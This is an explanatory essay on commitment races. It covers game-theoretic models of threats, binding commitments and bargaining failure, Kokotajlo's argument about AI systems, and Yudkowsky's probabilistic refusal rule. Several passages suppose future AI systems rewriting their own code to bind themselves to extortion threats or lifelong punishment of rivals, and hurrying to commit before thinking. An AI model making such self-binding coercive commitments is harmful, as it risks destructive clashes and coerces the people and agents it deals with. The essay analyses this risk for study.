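# Commitment races: agents that hurry to make binding threats, and whether there is a general solution

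## Threats, commitments and the games used to study them

A commitment race is a situation in which each of several agents gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to, although all of them would do better if all waited. Daniel Kokotajlo named the situation in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He had in mind future AI systems, which might rewrite their own code to punish anyone who bullies them, and discover too late that others had done the same with a different idea of bullying. Economists had worked out most of the underlying ideas in the 1950s while thinking about wage talks, tariffs and nuclear deterrence. These ideas apply to any agent, meaning anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm, a state or a program.

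### Chicken and the missing steering wheel

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game, in this sense, has players, a set of options for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player wants each possible outcome. In Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Call them Alice and Bob. With the payoffs in Wikipedia's *Chicken (game)*, and Alice's number first, the game looks like this:

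| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Alice goes straight** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

An agent's best response is the choice that gives it the most, taking the other side's behaviour as fixed. If Bob swerves, Alice's best response is to go straight, which gives her +1 instead of 0. If Bob goes straight, her best response is to swerve, which gives her −1 instead of −10. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each agent's choice is a best response to the others', so nobody can gain by changing only their own choice.

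Chicken has two equilibria in which the drivers do not randomise. In one, Alice goes straight and Bob swerves, and in the other they do the reverse. In a third equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 9/10. Swerving and going straight then both have an expected payoff of −0.1, and the drivers crash one time in a hundred. Alice and Bob cannot tell from these equilibria which one they are in. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection, and it is the whole difficulty in Chicken because each driver prefers a different equilibrium.

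Now let Alice pull off her steering wheel and throw it out of the window where Bob can see it. She has lost an option and received nothing for it. But Bob now faces a car that will certainly go straight, his best response is to swerve, and Alice gets her +1. She has made a commitment: a binding restriction on her own later choices, which holds even when keeping it has become costly. (If Bob threw out his own wheel at the same moment, they both get −10, which is the race in miniature.)

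The economist Thomas Schelling gave this idea its classic statement in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), where he wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The essay became chapter 2 of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980). Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, credits the book with a fundamental influence on game theory. In Schelling's own example, the driver keeps his steering wheel and speeds up until he can no longer stop. The other driver has to yield once he realises this. In a phrase Schelling borrowed from accident law, the committed driver has left the other driver with the "last clear chance" to avoid the crash.

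### What makes a commitment credible

Few bargaining situations offer a physical way to commit, such as throwing away a steering wheel, so most of Schelling's essay is about other ways to do it. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. He can announce that he will go no higher, but the seller knows that he would. If he instead makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, then buying at $17,000 would leave him $2,000 worse off than not buying the house. If the seller can see the bet, she must sell at $16,000 or lose the sale.

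A commitment or threat is credible when the other side has good reason to expect its maker to carry it out. The buyer's announcement gave the seller no such reason. His bet does, but she can try to undo it by offering the third party a modest sum to release him, pointing out that otherwise she will sell at $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. Schelling's other devices can also fail. A negotiator can stake his reputation on standing firm, but this works only if there is an audience. A principal can hand the matter to an agent whose salary depends on not giving way, provided the other side cannot reach the principal.

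The size of the penalty also matters. Suppose that in Chicken, Alice keeps her steering wheel but bets that she will not swerve. If Bob goes straight, she gets −1 by swerving and −10 by crashing, so the bet changes her best response only if its stake is more than 9. With a stake of 5, she would still swerve. Bob can work this out, so he goes straight, and Alice gets −6 instead of the −1 she could have had without the bet. Schelling pointed out, for games of his own, that a penalty too small to change what the player would do is simply a loss.

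### Threats, warnings and promises

Throwing out the wheel commits Alice unconditionally to going straight, whereas a threat is conditional because it commits her to a particular response to what Bob does. The philosopher Derek Parfit used the word "threat" more narrowly than everyday speech does in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he asked whether ignoring threats can be rational. If someone says that she will do X unless you do Y, Parfit calls this a warning if her doing X would be worse for you but not for her, and a threat if it would be worse for both of you. Schelling made nearly the same distinction by asking whether the speaker would have any incentive to follow through. On his account, telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning, while telling him that you will shoot is a threat.

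*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how extortion works and how to prevent it, gives an example in which Alice and Bob each own $10,000 and care only about money. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500. She says she will press it unless he sends her $1,000. This is a threat in Parfit's sense because pressing the button would cost her money. If pressing it cost her nothing, her statement would be a warning.

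That $500 cost also makes the threat hard to believe. Once Bob has refused, pressing the button would cost Alice money and gain her nothing, so she won't press it if she is still free to choose. If Bob sees this, he can keep his $1,000. But suppose Alice has wired the button to go off by itself unless the payment arrives. Bob then chooses between $9,000 and nothing. If he pays, Alice never loses the $500, so an agent can want to be bound to a threat it would hate to carry out.

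Schelling argued that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the victim. In one of his examples, a man on your porch says he will stab himself unless you give him $10. If you believe him and would rather pay than watch, you pay, however much worse the stabbing would be for him. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, however, lists something like greater harm to the victim among its conditions for extortion to work well. Schelling is right if the players are perfectly informed and rational, because a threat that is certain to work never has to be carried out. But he adds that people make mistakes, and then the harm to the threatener matters. If a binding threat has a probability *p* of failing, Alice can expect to gain $1,000 × (1 − *p*) and lose $500 × *p*, so the threat is worth making as long as *p* is below two thirds. If pressing the button cost her $9,000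 instead of $500, the threat would be worth making only if *p* were below one tenth.

A promise also binds someone to an act that they may later prefer to avoid, but the other side wants the act done. Schelling's example is a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would like to let his prisoner go. The prisoner would gladly swear not to identify him, but they may find no way to make the oath binding. Companies have solved a version of this problem through the "right" to be sued, without which nobody would lend them money. Schelling suggested that a promise differs from a threat because the person who receives it can enforce it or waive it. Bob would gladly waive Alice's threat, but he has no power to. Many demands need both a threat and a promise. A hostage-taker has to convince the family that he will kill the hostage if they refuse to pay and that he will not if they pay.

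### Two ways to divide ten dollars

Most of the debate over commitment races uses games in which players must agree on how to split a sum or risk losing all of it. In the Ultimatum Game, played once over $10, a proposer offers a division and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder accepts, each gets the proposed share. Otherwise, both get nothing.

A responder who cares only about money does best to accept an offer of $1, so a proposer who expects this offers $1 and keeps $9. An even split is also a Nash equilibrium. If the responder plans to reject anything under $5, the proposer's best response is to offer $5, and the plan costs her nothing because she never has to act on it. Her plan is a threat, because rejecting a $1 offer would cost her $1 as well as costing the proposer $9. Game theorists often add a stricter test, subgame perfection, which requires each player's plan to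 be a best response from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches. Only equilibria with very low offers pass this test.

Commitment can reverse this result. Suppose the responder could visibly bind herself, before any offer, to reject everything under $9. The proposer would then have to choose between $1 and nothing. So the proposer has the advantage in the Ultimatum Game only as long as nobody can commit before the offer.

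In the demand game, two players simultaneously claim shares of 10. If the claims add up to 10 or less, both get what they claimed; otherwise both get nothing. Claims of 5 and 5 form a Nash equilibrium, but so do 6 and 4, or 9 and 1, because either player would get less by changing their claim alone. Even 10 and 10 is an equilibrium, since neither player can get anything by changing only their own claim. The payoffs therefore rule out very little. Most people would choose 5 and 5 because they share a sense of fairness, but two players who each sincerely believe they deserve 6 would get nothing.

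### Agents that ignore how they got here

Whether a threat works depends on who receives it. Kokotajlo's argument is about agents he calls consequentialists, a term he uses more narrowly than moral philosophers, who apply it to theories that judge acts by their results. His consequentialists choose entirely by the expected consequences of the actions now open to them, regardless of whether someone's malice produced those options. He doesn't count "obeying the moral law" as a consequence, because that would make everyone a consequentialist. He admits that the definition is fuzzy, but a variation on Bob's case shows its purpose.

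Suppose a flood will destroy Bob's $10,000 unless he spends $1,000 on sandbags. Now suppose that instead of a flood, Alice's self-firing button will destroy the money unless he pays her $1,000. A consequentialist in the narrow sense pays in both cases, because each leaves him with $9,000 if he pays and nothing if he doesn't. A Bob who follows a rule against paying extortionists, or who resents what Alice has done to him, buys the sandbags but refuses to pay Alice. Neither Bob fits the definition, because a rule or Alice's past behavior affects his choice, and he isn't simply comparing what happens next.

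Narrow consequentialists may still refuse to give in to a threat because of the future consequences. Bob, for example, may refuse to pay Alice if paying would attract ten more extortionists. Kokotajlo grants that such reputational effects usually dominate in ordinary life, so even a child who thinks this way may refuse to hand over his lunch money. Kokotajlo is concerned with cases where the stakes are too high, or reputational effects too weak, for that to help. In those cases, he writes, consequentialists are both "bullies" and "cowards" because they threaten whenever they expect the victim to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves.

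### Decision theories and program games

A decision theory is a general rule for choosing among options, given what an agent believes and wants. Causal decision theory recommends the option whose effects the agent expects to be best, while evidential decision theory recommends the option the agent would be gladdest to learn it had chosen. The two theories can lead to different choices when Alice plays Chicken against an exact copy of herself. If she reasons evidentially, she swerves, because her swerving means that the copy swerves too, which gives her 0 rather than the −10 she would get if both went straight. If she reasons causally, she treats the copy's choice as unaffected by hers, and goes straight if she is more than 90 percent confident that the copy will swerve.

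The difference also applies to threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that a pure causal decision theorist might be unable to commit to carrying out a threat, so others could safely ignore it, and that it would give in to sufficiently credible threats. The inability to commit holds only if the agent has no external commitment device. A causal decision theorist with a detachable steering wheel would throw it out, because doing so causes Bob to swerve. The same essay argues that agents that consider correlations as well as effects should refuse to pay if being the kind of agent that refuses makes them sufficiently less likely to be threatened. Once a threat has been made, this reason for refusing seems out of date. That is one motive for updateless decision theory, in which an agent keeps to the policy that looked best given its earlier beliefs.

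Such correlations are easiest to study in a program game, in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. The standard example uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is a copy of itself and betrays otherwise. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate, and neither player gains by switching to another program.

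Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves. In a program game they would have one, because each player's program is a commitment that everybody can inspect. But this settles little about threats. Alice's program might predict that Bob's will refuse to pay, and so never make a threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds it just as plausible that Alice's program verifiably commits to following through, and that Bob's program predicts this and pays. The essay finds no obvious solution even when all the code is visible, and it leaves open whether better prediction favours the side that threatens or the side under threat.

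## How a race to commit arises and why it can end in loss for everyone

Kokotajlo's argument in *The Commitment Races problem* starts from the premise that narrow consequentialists readily give in to credible commitments. If Bob is one, anyone who can show him such a commitment before he chooses can largely determine his choice.

Alice therefore gains by committing before Bob does. If she is a narrow consequentialist too, Bob likewise gains by committing first. He also has a defensive reason to do so, since nobody profits from threatening someone who has already committed to refuse. In the discussion under his post, Kokotajlo stressed that an agent that only wants to be left alone has the same reason to commit early as one that wants to take everything.

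An agent about to bind itself would normally want to think first, because it may have to live with the result for a very long time. According to Kokotajlo, an agent that commits too soon may do something foolish out of ignorance, and one that commits too late may lack the commitment when it needs it. Even an agent with no rivals in sight has to balance these risks. The race begins because part of the gain from committing early comes at the other agent's expense. Each agent counts that gain and ignores the other's loss, so each stops thinking sooner than would be best for both together. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to take the larger part of a growing pot or to pass. Both would do well to let the pot grow, but each does better by taking it one turn before the other would, and reasoning backwards from the last turn leads the first player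 to take it at once.

Kokotajlo argues that agents may commit before they are clever enough to see the danger and choose a better commitment. An AI system early in its development has a motive to bind itself before it has worked out what a wiser version of itself would want. Kokotajlo hopes that any system foolish enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other arguments for acting immediately, and so be too foolish to hurt anyone, but he doesn't count on it. He is right to be cautious, because an agent that hurries to commit may be making no mistake, given what it expects the others to do.

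The last premise is that commitments can clash when agents make them without knowing what the others have committed to, as when both drivers throw out their steering wheels. Kokotajlo claims only that the stakes justify much more thought than people had given the problem, not that AI systems will probably end up in such a clash.

### First in what each has learned

Committing earlier helps only if the other side learns of the commitment before making its own. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, a survey of economic theories of war, quote an example from Schelling in which two people haggle by letter. A firm offer binds its writer as soon as he signs it, but the other side cannot know about it until the letter arrives. Suppose Alice signs on Monday, and Bob signs on Tuesday, before her letter arrives. Alice's offer could not influence Bob's, because he didn't know about it when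 he signed. They are now bound to incompatible offers, and there is no sale.

In Kokotajlo's account, each agent learns about the others along its own subjective timeline, and at every point a consequentialist yields to the commitments it has learned about so far. Alice counts as first if Bob learns of her commitment before he has made his.

When agents can predict each other, the one that acts later can still have the advantage of moving first. Suppose Alice reads Bob's source code on Monday and works out that on Friday he will bind himself to demand 8 out of 10, whatever she does. If she is a narrow consequentialist, she settles for 2, although Bob has not done anything yet. Bob was first in logical time, the order in which agents work out facts about each other by reasoning, and Alice lost the larger share because she could predict him. One commenter had suggested that the race is about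 knowledge and that the better-informed agent will usually win. Kokotajlo agreed that knowledge matters but gave a similar case in which an agent that knows nothing commits to a plan that favours it, with war as the alternative, and gets its way against a well-informed coward.

A commitment race can arise without an external deadline. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, an essay on agents that bargain through programs, the time for preliminary moves ends once both agents know which single program the other has committed to. That timing depends on when they choose their programs and check each other's. Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to commit early is worst when agents bargain purely by reasoning about each other, without exchanging messages. Others are then watching an agent's thoughts and acting on them, so it cannot bluff, and every further minute of thinking may reveal another agent's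 commitment that it will give in to. The same pressure applies to going updateless, which he likens to making many commitments at once.

### The race in numbers

A simplified version of the demand game shows how a race to commit can hurt both players. Two players divide a sum of 10, and each either commits to taking 8 or waits. If only one commits, that player gets 8 and the other gets 2. If both wait, they get 5 each. If both commit, neither gets anything, because their claims add up to 16.

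| | Bob commits to 8 | Bob waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice commits to 8** | 0, 0 | 8, 2 |
| **Alice waits** | 2, 8 | 5, 5 |

Let *p* be the probability that Bob commits. Alice expects 8(1 − *p*) if she commits and 2*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 3*p*, if she waits. Committing is better for her when *p* is below 0.6. If she thinks *p* is 0.5, she expects 4 from committing and 3.5 from waiting, so she does better to commit despite a 50% chance of getting nothing.

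As in Chicken, there are two equilibria in which one player commits and the other waits. These waste nothing, but the players have no way to tell which of them should wait. In the only equilibrium where both players use the same strategy, each commits with probability 0.6. Both commit, and lose everything, 36 percent of the time. In 48 percent of cases one gets 8 and the other 2, and in the remaining 16 percent they split the money evenly. Each gets 3.2 on average, but would get 5 if both waited.

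Alice could avoid the worst outcome by finding out what Bob has done before she chooses. But if Bob knows that she will look first and then choose her best response, he is certain to commit, and she gets 2. She is better off joining the race, even with its 36 percent chance of ruin.

Larger demands cause larger losses. Suppose the players can commit to a demand *d* between 5 and 10, instead of 8. Each then commits with probability (*d* − 5)/5 and has an expected payoff of *d*(10 − *d*)/5. With demands of 6, they clash in 4 percent of cases and each expects 4.8, a loss of 0.2. With demands of 9, they clash in 64 percent of cases and each expects 1.8, a loss of 3.2.

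### What the economists' models add

In this example the demand is fixed in advance and a commitment always holds. *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) studies bargainers who choose their own demands and cannot be sure of sticking to them. Each decides whether to attempt a commitment and how much to ask for. If the demands are incompatible, each bargainer learns how much he would lose by backing down, but not how much the other would lose. Each then chooses whether to stand firm or back down, and if both stand firm, there is no deal.

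*Bargaining with uncertain commitment* (Dutta 2011) reproduces the main result with slightly simpler payoffs, which are easy to follow with numbers. Suppose the pot is 10 and each player has a 20 percent chance of finding that she would lose too much by backing down. Otherwise she loses nothing by backing down. If both back down, each gets what the other had offered plus half of what remains. Alice and Bob are about to demand 5 each, and Alice wonders whether to demand 6 instead.

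| After incompatible demands | Chance | Alice gets, if Bob demands 5 | Alice gets, if Bob also demands 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither can back down | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| Only Bob can back down | 16% | 6 | 6 |
| Only Alice can back down | 16% | 5 | 4 |
| Both can back down | 64% | 5.5 | 5 |
| **Expected** | | **5.28** | **4.8** |

Alice raises her expected share from 5 to 5.28 by demanding 6. Bob can reason the same way, and once both demand 6, each expects 4.8. Neither can restore an expected share of 5 alone, because a player who goes back to demanding 5 while the other still demands 6 expects only 4.32. Dutta proves that both players demanding 6 is an equilibrium here, and that every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement when the chance of being unable to back down is below one half.

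So, surprisingly, Crawford finds that the risk is unavoidable when commitments are *unlikely* to hold. When commitments will probably hold, anyone who asks for more than 5 runs a large risk of meeting an opponent who cannot back down, and equilibria without conflict typically exist.

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen obtained a starker result in *Disagreement and Authority* (2007), which considers negotiators who can bind themselves irrevocably at a low but positive cost. In two equilibria one side gets everything, and in the only symmetric equilibrium the two sides fail to agree with high probability. Their 2008 article, *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, also covers attempts that can fail. According to Baliga and Sjöström's summary, if each attempt has a small cost and succeeds with probability *q* below 1, both players try to commit and demand the most that an uncommitted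 opponent would accept, and conflict follows with probability *q*².

This result can be checked in a simple case where the players split 10 evenly if neither attempt succeeds, and an uncommitted player accepts even a share of zero, so a player who alone succeeds takes all 10. If Bob isn't trying to commit, an attempt raises Alice's expected share from 5 to 5 + 5*q*. If Bob is trying, an attempt raises her share from 5(1 − *q*) to 5(1 − *q*)(1 + *q*), a gain of 5*q*(1 − *q*). This second gain is smaller, so if an attempt costs less than that, Alice should try whether or not Bob does. The same goes for Bob, and both succeed with probability *q*². With *q* at 0.6, they clash in 36 percent of cases and each expects 3.2 before the cost. These figures match those in the race above, but there the fear of a clash made each player hold back 40 percent of the time. Here both always try, and they avoid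 a clash only when at least one attempt fails.

Both conditions in the theorem, a positive cost and some chance of failure, are necessary. If attempts never fail, 5*q*(1 − *q*) is zero, so when Bob is sure to make an attempt, Alice would bear the cost of her own and gain nothing. This is why there are equilibria in which one side gives up and the other takes everything. If attempts cost nothing, both players can bind themselves to demanding 5, and when *q* is above one half, neither gains by switching to a larger demand. A small cost means this is no longer an equilibrium, because each player can skip the attempt, save the cost and still get 5.

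Dutta objects that a failed attempt at commitment in this model forces the bargainer to back down whatever the other side does. A real bargainer who would lose little by backing down would still stand firm if he expected the other to give in. In Dutta's own model, the loss from backing down can take any value in a range, and both sides learn it almost exactly before their final choice. If both face the same loss, disagreement cannot occur in equilibrium, because a greedier demand makes it harder for the other side to give in and so strengthens the other side's commitment. In Dutta's newer model, from *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately. So the economists have shown that conflict can be inevitable when both sides can commit, but not that it always is, and that the answer depends on fine details of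 how commitments hold and what each side knows.

High stakes do not necessarily make the players more careful. In one model that Baliga and Sjöström present, two countries may each try to seize disputed territory, and neither knows how great the drawbacks of an attempt would be for the other. If war becomes more destructive, a country that faces a successful land grab concedes more to avoid war. This makes land grabs more attractive, so both countries attempt them more often, and war becomes more likely. Their survey's historical examples include the Ohio River Valley in the 1750s, where Britain and France sent expeditions and built forts to claim the land. Local decisions led to fighting that neither government had wanted, and neither felt able to back down.

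These models support the part of Kokotajlo's argument that is easiest to doubt, which is that two agents can know how much they are bargaining over, know that they are both rational, and still lose all of it while each does the best it can for itself. But the players in these models don't hurry. The rules make them commit without seeing each other's commitments, and they already understand the game, so they would gain nothing from thinking longer. Kokotajlo's agents choose how much to find out before they commit, and they may not have thought of the commitments that would serve them best. In the models, players whose commitments conflict usually lose only what they were bargaining over, whereas an AI system that had bound itself to punish others could go on doing damage after the bargaining had failed.

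The fit is closer on timing. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, which builds on the 2008 result, describes clashing commitments as possibly unavoidable if bargainers can attempt them only before the negotiations and cannot be sure of success. An AI system that rewrites its own code before it meets its rivals satisfies the first condition but may not satisfy the second, since Kokotajlo expects such systems to bind themselves much more reliably than people can. Their commitments would then be closer to the irrevocable ones in the 2007 paper, where either one side takes everything or conflict is very likely. In all of these models, a player who is still free to choose accepts a bad offer when refusing would leave her worse off. The models describe narrow consequentialists and leave open whether a rational agent has to be one.

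### Reputation, blindfolds, power and flexibility

Ruinous threats are rare in ordinary life, but if that is because governments suppress them, it is only weak evidence that the argument fails for agents with no authority above them. One commenter on *The Commitment Races problem* objected that it treats games in isolation, when real ones belong to a larger context in which reputation and collusion upset the analysis. For example, a driver who throws away his steering wheel may have a friend standing by with a new one. Kokotajlo had anticipated part of this objection in the post. He argued that people find it very hard to bind themselves to lifelong revenge, but an AI system might do it by altering its code, and might find it easier to convince others that it had. Some AI systems might also be harder to retaliate against, and reputation might restrain them less if they didn't expect to live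 among other powerful agents ready to bully anyone who shows weakness. He added that people do make brutal threats and fight destructive wars, especially where there is no government. In a later comment he observed that most people would probably pay to free a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is not a major problem, because governments suppress it.

Repeated meetings don't remove the advantage of committing first, either. According to the folk theorem, a group of results about repeated games, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the minimum the others could force on them. If Bob expects Alice to punish him forever for any split other than 8 for her and 2 for him, he does best to take his 2 every time. So reputation, which can discourage threats, can also sustain a bad bargain. The theorem doesn't show that the first mover wins, as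 Kokotajlo conceded when another commenter asked about it. It allows many stable outcomes, and he thinks a player who credibly commits first can steer both players toward the one she prefers.

One commenter proposed refusing to look at the other side's commitments, since a commitment only influences those who know about it. If Bob drives with a blindfold on, Alice gains nothing by throwing out her steering wheel, and if they both wear blindfolds, neither has any reason to do it. The commenter also suggested adding a scanner that beeps when the other car swerves. Kokotajlo replied that refusing to look is very like a commitment. Bob binds himself to act on what he already believes, in the hope that Alice will notice and adjust, but she may have thrown out her wheel already. The drivers now have a reason to put on their blindfolds quickly, and if each expects the other to keep watching, they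 can both drive straight ahead and crash. The commenter disputed some of this, arguing that extra information from a scanner does no harm unless the other driver knows about it. Two blindfolds would be better than two missing steering wheels, as long as both drivers put them on before either has committed. The players would then be back in ordinary Chicken, where the symmetric equilibrium in the earlier example led to a crash only one time in a hundred.

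Another commenter accepted most of the argument but doubted its importance, because a threat can't extract more from its victim than the harm it threatens. If Alice can do Bob at most $1,000 of damage, she can't get more than $1,000 out of him, however well she bargains. If she can do him enormous damage, she is probably so powerful that she has little need to influence him. Threats would then matter only between agents of similar strength, or where destroying is much easier than creating, and the commenter thought both cases unlikely. The commenter is right about the limit, but cases where destroying is much easier are not hard to imagine. The button in the earlier extortion example wiped out $10,000 at a cost of $500, and a poor country with nuclear weapons has some hold over a rich one. Kokotajlo agreed that raw power is probably more desirable than bargaining power, and that on Earth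 one AI system might get so far ahead that bargaining hardly matters. But where no agent is that far ahead, each has the same private reason to commit early, even if it would have preferred more power to a better bargaining position.

Binding oneself also means giving up options that one may want later. People can break an oath and accept the damage to their reputation, but an agent that can truly enforce its own restrictions cannot escape them, so one commenter expected such an agent to be far more hesitant to commit. Kokotajlo answered that his argument already includes this drawback in the balance between committing too soon and too late. In the 8-or-wait game, suppose the lost flexibility lowers a committing player's payoff by *k*, whatever the other does. Committing is then the better choice only when *p* is below (3 − *k*)/5. If *k* is 1, each player commits 40 percent of the time,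 and they clash in 16 percent of cases instead of 36. Each expects 3.8 instead of 3.2, because the other player is less likely to commit.

If *k* is 3 or more, neither player has a reason to race and both get 5. But committing against a player who waits gains 3 in total, so flexibility stops this race only when it is worth at least as much as that entire gain. An agent could give up less flexibility by attaching conditions to its commitment, though it would then face the same pressure to settle the conditions early. An AI system at an early stage of development would also have to estimate the value of its future options before it knew what most of them were.

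## The view that rational agents would not race

In every race described so far, committing early helps because a player who is still free to choose gives in. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks a rational agent would not give in so reliably. In a reply to Kokotajlo, he wrote that commitment races happen only between agents who in some sense "act like idiots" when an opponent seems committed.

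Yudkowsky's example is an Ultimatum Game over $10 in which he is the proposer. He thinks $5 each is fair, but the responder has announced that she will reject anything under $6. He would offer her $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6, and otherwise offer less and let her reject it. On average she gets slightly less than $5, so she would have done better to ask for $5. His answer doesn't depend on when she made her commitment, so she gains nothing by making it earlier. If agents generally answered this way, and knew that the others did too, they would have no reason to hurry to commit.

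### The refusal rule

Suppose two players divide 10, and one of them thinks 5 each is fair. The other demands *d*, which is more than 5, and gets nothing if the first player refuses. If the first player accepts with probability *p*, the demander expects *p* × *d*. She could have had 5 for certain by demanding 5, so she expects less from the larger demand if *p* is below 5/*d*. The refusal rule is to accept an unfair demand only with a probability low enough that the demander does not expect to gain by making it.

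| Demand | Accept with probability just below | Demander expects just under | Other player expects just under | Average loss from the 10, just over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.833 | 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 0.714 | 5 | 2.14 | 2.86 |
| 8 | 0.625 | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 0.556 | 5 | 0.56 | 4.44 |

If the probability of acceptance were exactly 5/*d*, the demander would lose nothing by asking for more than 5, so the probability has to be slightly lower. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game*, an encyclopedia article that sets out Yudkowsky's proposal, suggests (5/*d*)^1.01. The demander then expects 4.99 from a demand of 6 and 4.97 from a demand of 9, so her expected payoff falls as her demand rises.

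The refusal rule removes the race from the 8-or-wait game in the previous section. Suppose any player who waits applies the rule when the other commits to 8. If Bob waits, Alice gets 5 by waiting and slightly less than 5 by committing. If Bob commits, she gets about 1.25 by waiting and nothing by committing. Alice does better by waiting in both cases, and so does Bob.

But a player who meets a commitment to 8 could get 2 for certain by giving in, while the rule leaves him with a gamble worth 1.25. Two of the decision theories introduced earlier say he should give in. A responder who reasons causally accepts even $1, as Arbital explains, because accepting makes him $1 richer. One who reasons evidentially also accepts, because he has already seen the offer and refusing it would be no evidence that it is higher. Yudkowsky favours logical decision theory, a family of theories in which an agent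 chooses as though it were deciding the output of its reasoning everywhere that reasoning occurs, including in the mind of someone predicting it. If the proposer predicted the responder's answer before making an offer, the responder's readiness to refuse helped to determine the offer. An updateless agent takes this into account even after seeing a low offer.

The protection comes from being predictable, and it can weaken if other responders accept low offers more often. In one of Arbital's examples, most responders accept an offer of $3 with probability 0.7, so a proposer who keeps $7 expects $4.90 and should offer $5 instead. But if more than one responder in 14 is a "dove" who accepts with probability 0.9, and the proposer can't tell them apart, offering $3 earns more on average. Responders who want fair offers then have to refuse more often than the table suggests. An opponent who commits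 because she wrongly expects surrender is a harder problem, since she is already committed by the time she is refused.

### Why not refuse outright?

A responder could also discourage greedy demands by rejecting every offer under $5, but people can honestly disagree about what is fair. If one player thinks she deserves $5.01 and the other won't let her have more than $5, they lose the whole $10 under flat refusal, but only about two cents on average under the refusal rule. If she sincerely thinks $6 is her fair share, the refusal rule gives her just under $5 on average and the other player about $3.33, so together they lose about $1.67.

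In Kokotajlo's worst case, two AI systems that have bound themselves to punish bullying end up at war because they define it slightly differently. Yudkowsky replied that he is "not locked into warfare with things that demand $6 instead of $5", and that he doesn't look for what such an opponent would hate most in order to threaten it back. His rule only removes the profit from an unfair demand, so a small disagreement does limited damage.

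The rule still does some damage, which may be unavoidable. According to Arbital, Yudkowsky devised it in response to a proof by the researcher Stuart Armstrong that no method of bargaining can always avoid waste and also give agents no incentive to lie about what they want. Yudkowsky accepted a little waste so that agents would have no incentive to lie.

### Where the rule came from

An earlier version appears in Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). Two agents that know each other's source code play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round they get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 5 and the victim gets 0. Over four rounds, they get 12 each if both always cooperate and 8 each if both always betray. Suppose that if Alice cooperates in all four rounds, Bob will cooperate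 in three and betray in one, giving her 9 and him 14. A narrow consequentialist would accept, because 9 is more than 8. Yudkowsky thought it obvious that a rational agent should refuse, since otherwise anyone who could read her code would offer her only this deal.

Refusing outright would leave each of them with 8. Yudkowsky's new idea was to look for bargains in between. Suppose Bob sincerely thinks that a fair outcome is 11 for Alice and 13 for himself. If Alice agrees to that, she rewards him for his opinion. But she can safely agree to 10 for herself and 11 for Bob. Bob then gets less than the 12 she was willing to give him, and Alice gets less than the 11 Bob thought she deserved, so neither gains from a self-serving idea of fairness. Yudkowsky's informal principle was that you can accept an unfair bargain as long as both sides do worse than under the bargain you consider fair.

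In the Ultimatum Game, no division gives both players less than their fair share, because every division adds up to $10. The responder can create such an outcome by refusing at random. If the responder accepts an offer of $4 with a probability slightly below 5/6, the proposer gets just under $5 on average and the responder gets just under $3.33, both less than the fair share of $5.

In the comments on the 2013 post, Armstrong proposed giving each side what the other side thinks it deserves. Alice would get 11 and Bob 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. Another commenter pointed out that Bob's opinion would then affect only Alice's payoff. Bob could lower her share without lowering his own, and even a slightly spiteful agent would do so. A small penalty for every departure from the fair bargain gives him a reason not to. This penalty is the same margin that separates "slightly below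 5/6" from 5/6.

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) turns the principle into a formal procedure. Each player has a set of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. The procedure picks an outcome that is in every player's set, such that no other outcome in every set is better for everyone. Such an outcome always exists if the sets meet a technical condition. In one example, mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each player and mutual betrayal is worth 0. Each player thinks it should be free to betray a tenth of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. If a player gets less than 1.1, it insists that the other get less than 0.8, by 0.1 for every unit of its own shortfall. Both end up with about 0.77, nearly a quarter less than mutual cooperation would give them, but more than the 0 they would get by flatly refusing to compromise.

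Yudkowsky later put the random version into *Planecrash*, a serial novel that he co-wrote. Children in an invented society called dath ilan solve a puzzle in pairs to earn 12 sweets, and one child in each pair proposes a division. Older children explain that if someone offers you 5 of the 12, you should accept with slightly less than 6/7 probability. For an offer of 4, the probability should be a little further below 6/8. *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an essay, restates the rule for a sum of $10 and includes the story's reason for leniency, which is that an unfair offer might be an honest mistake. In the story, a child whose offer is refused also knows that the other child is following a rule, not punishing her. The rule gives neither of them a reason to exaggerate, so there is less shouting.

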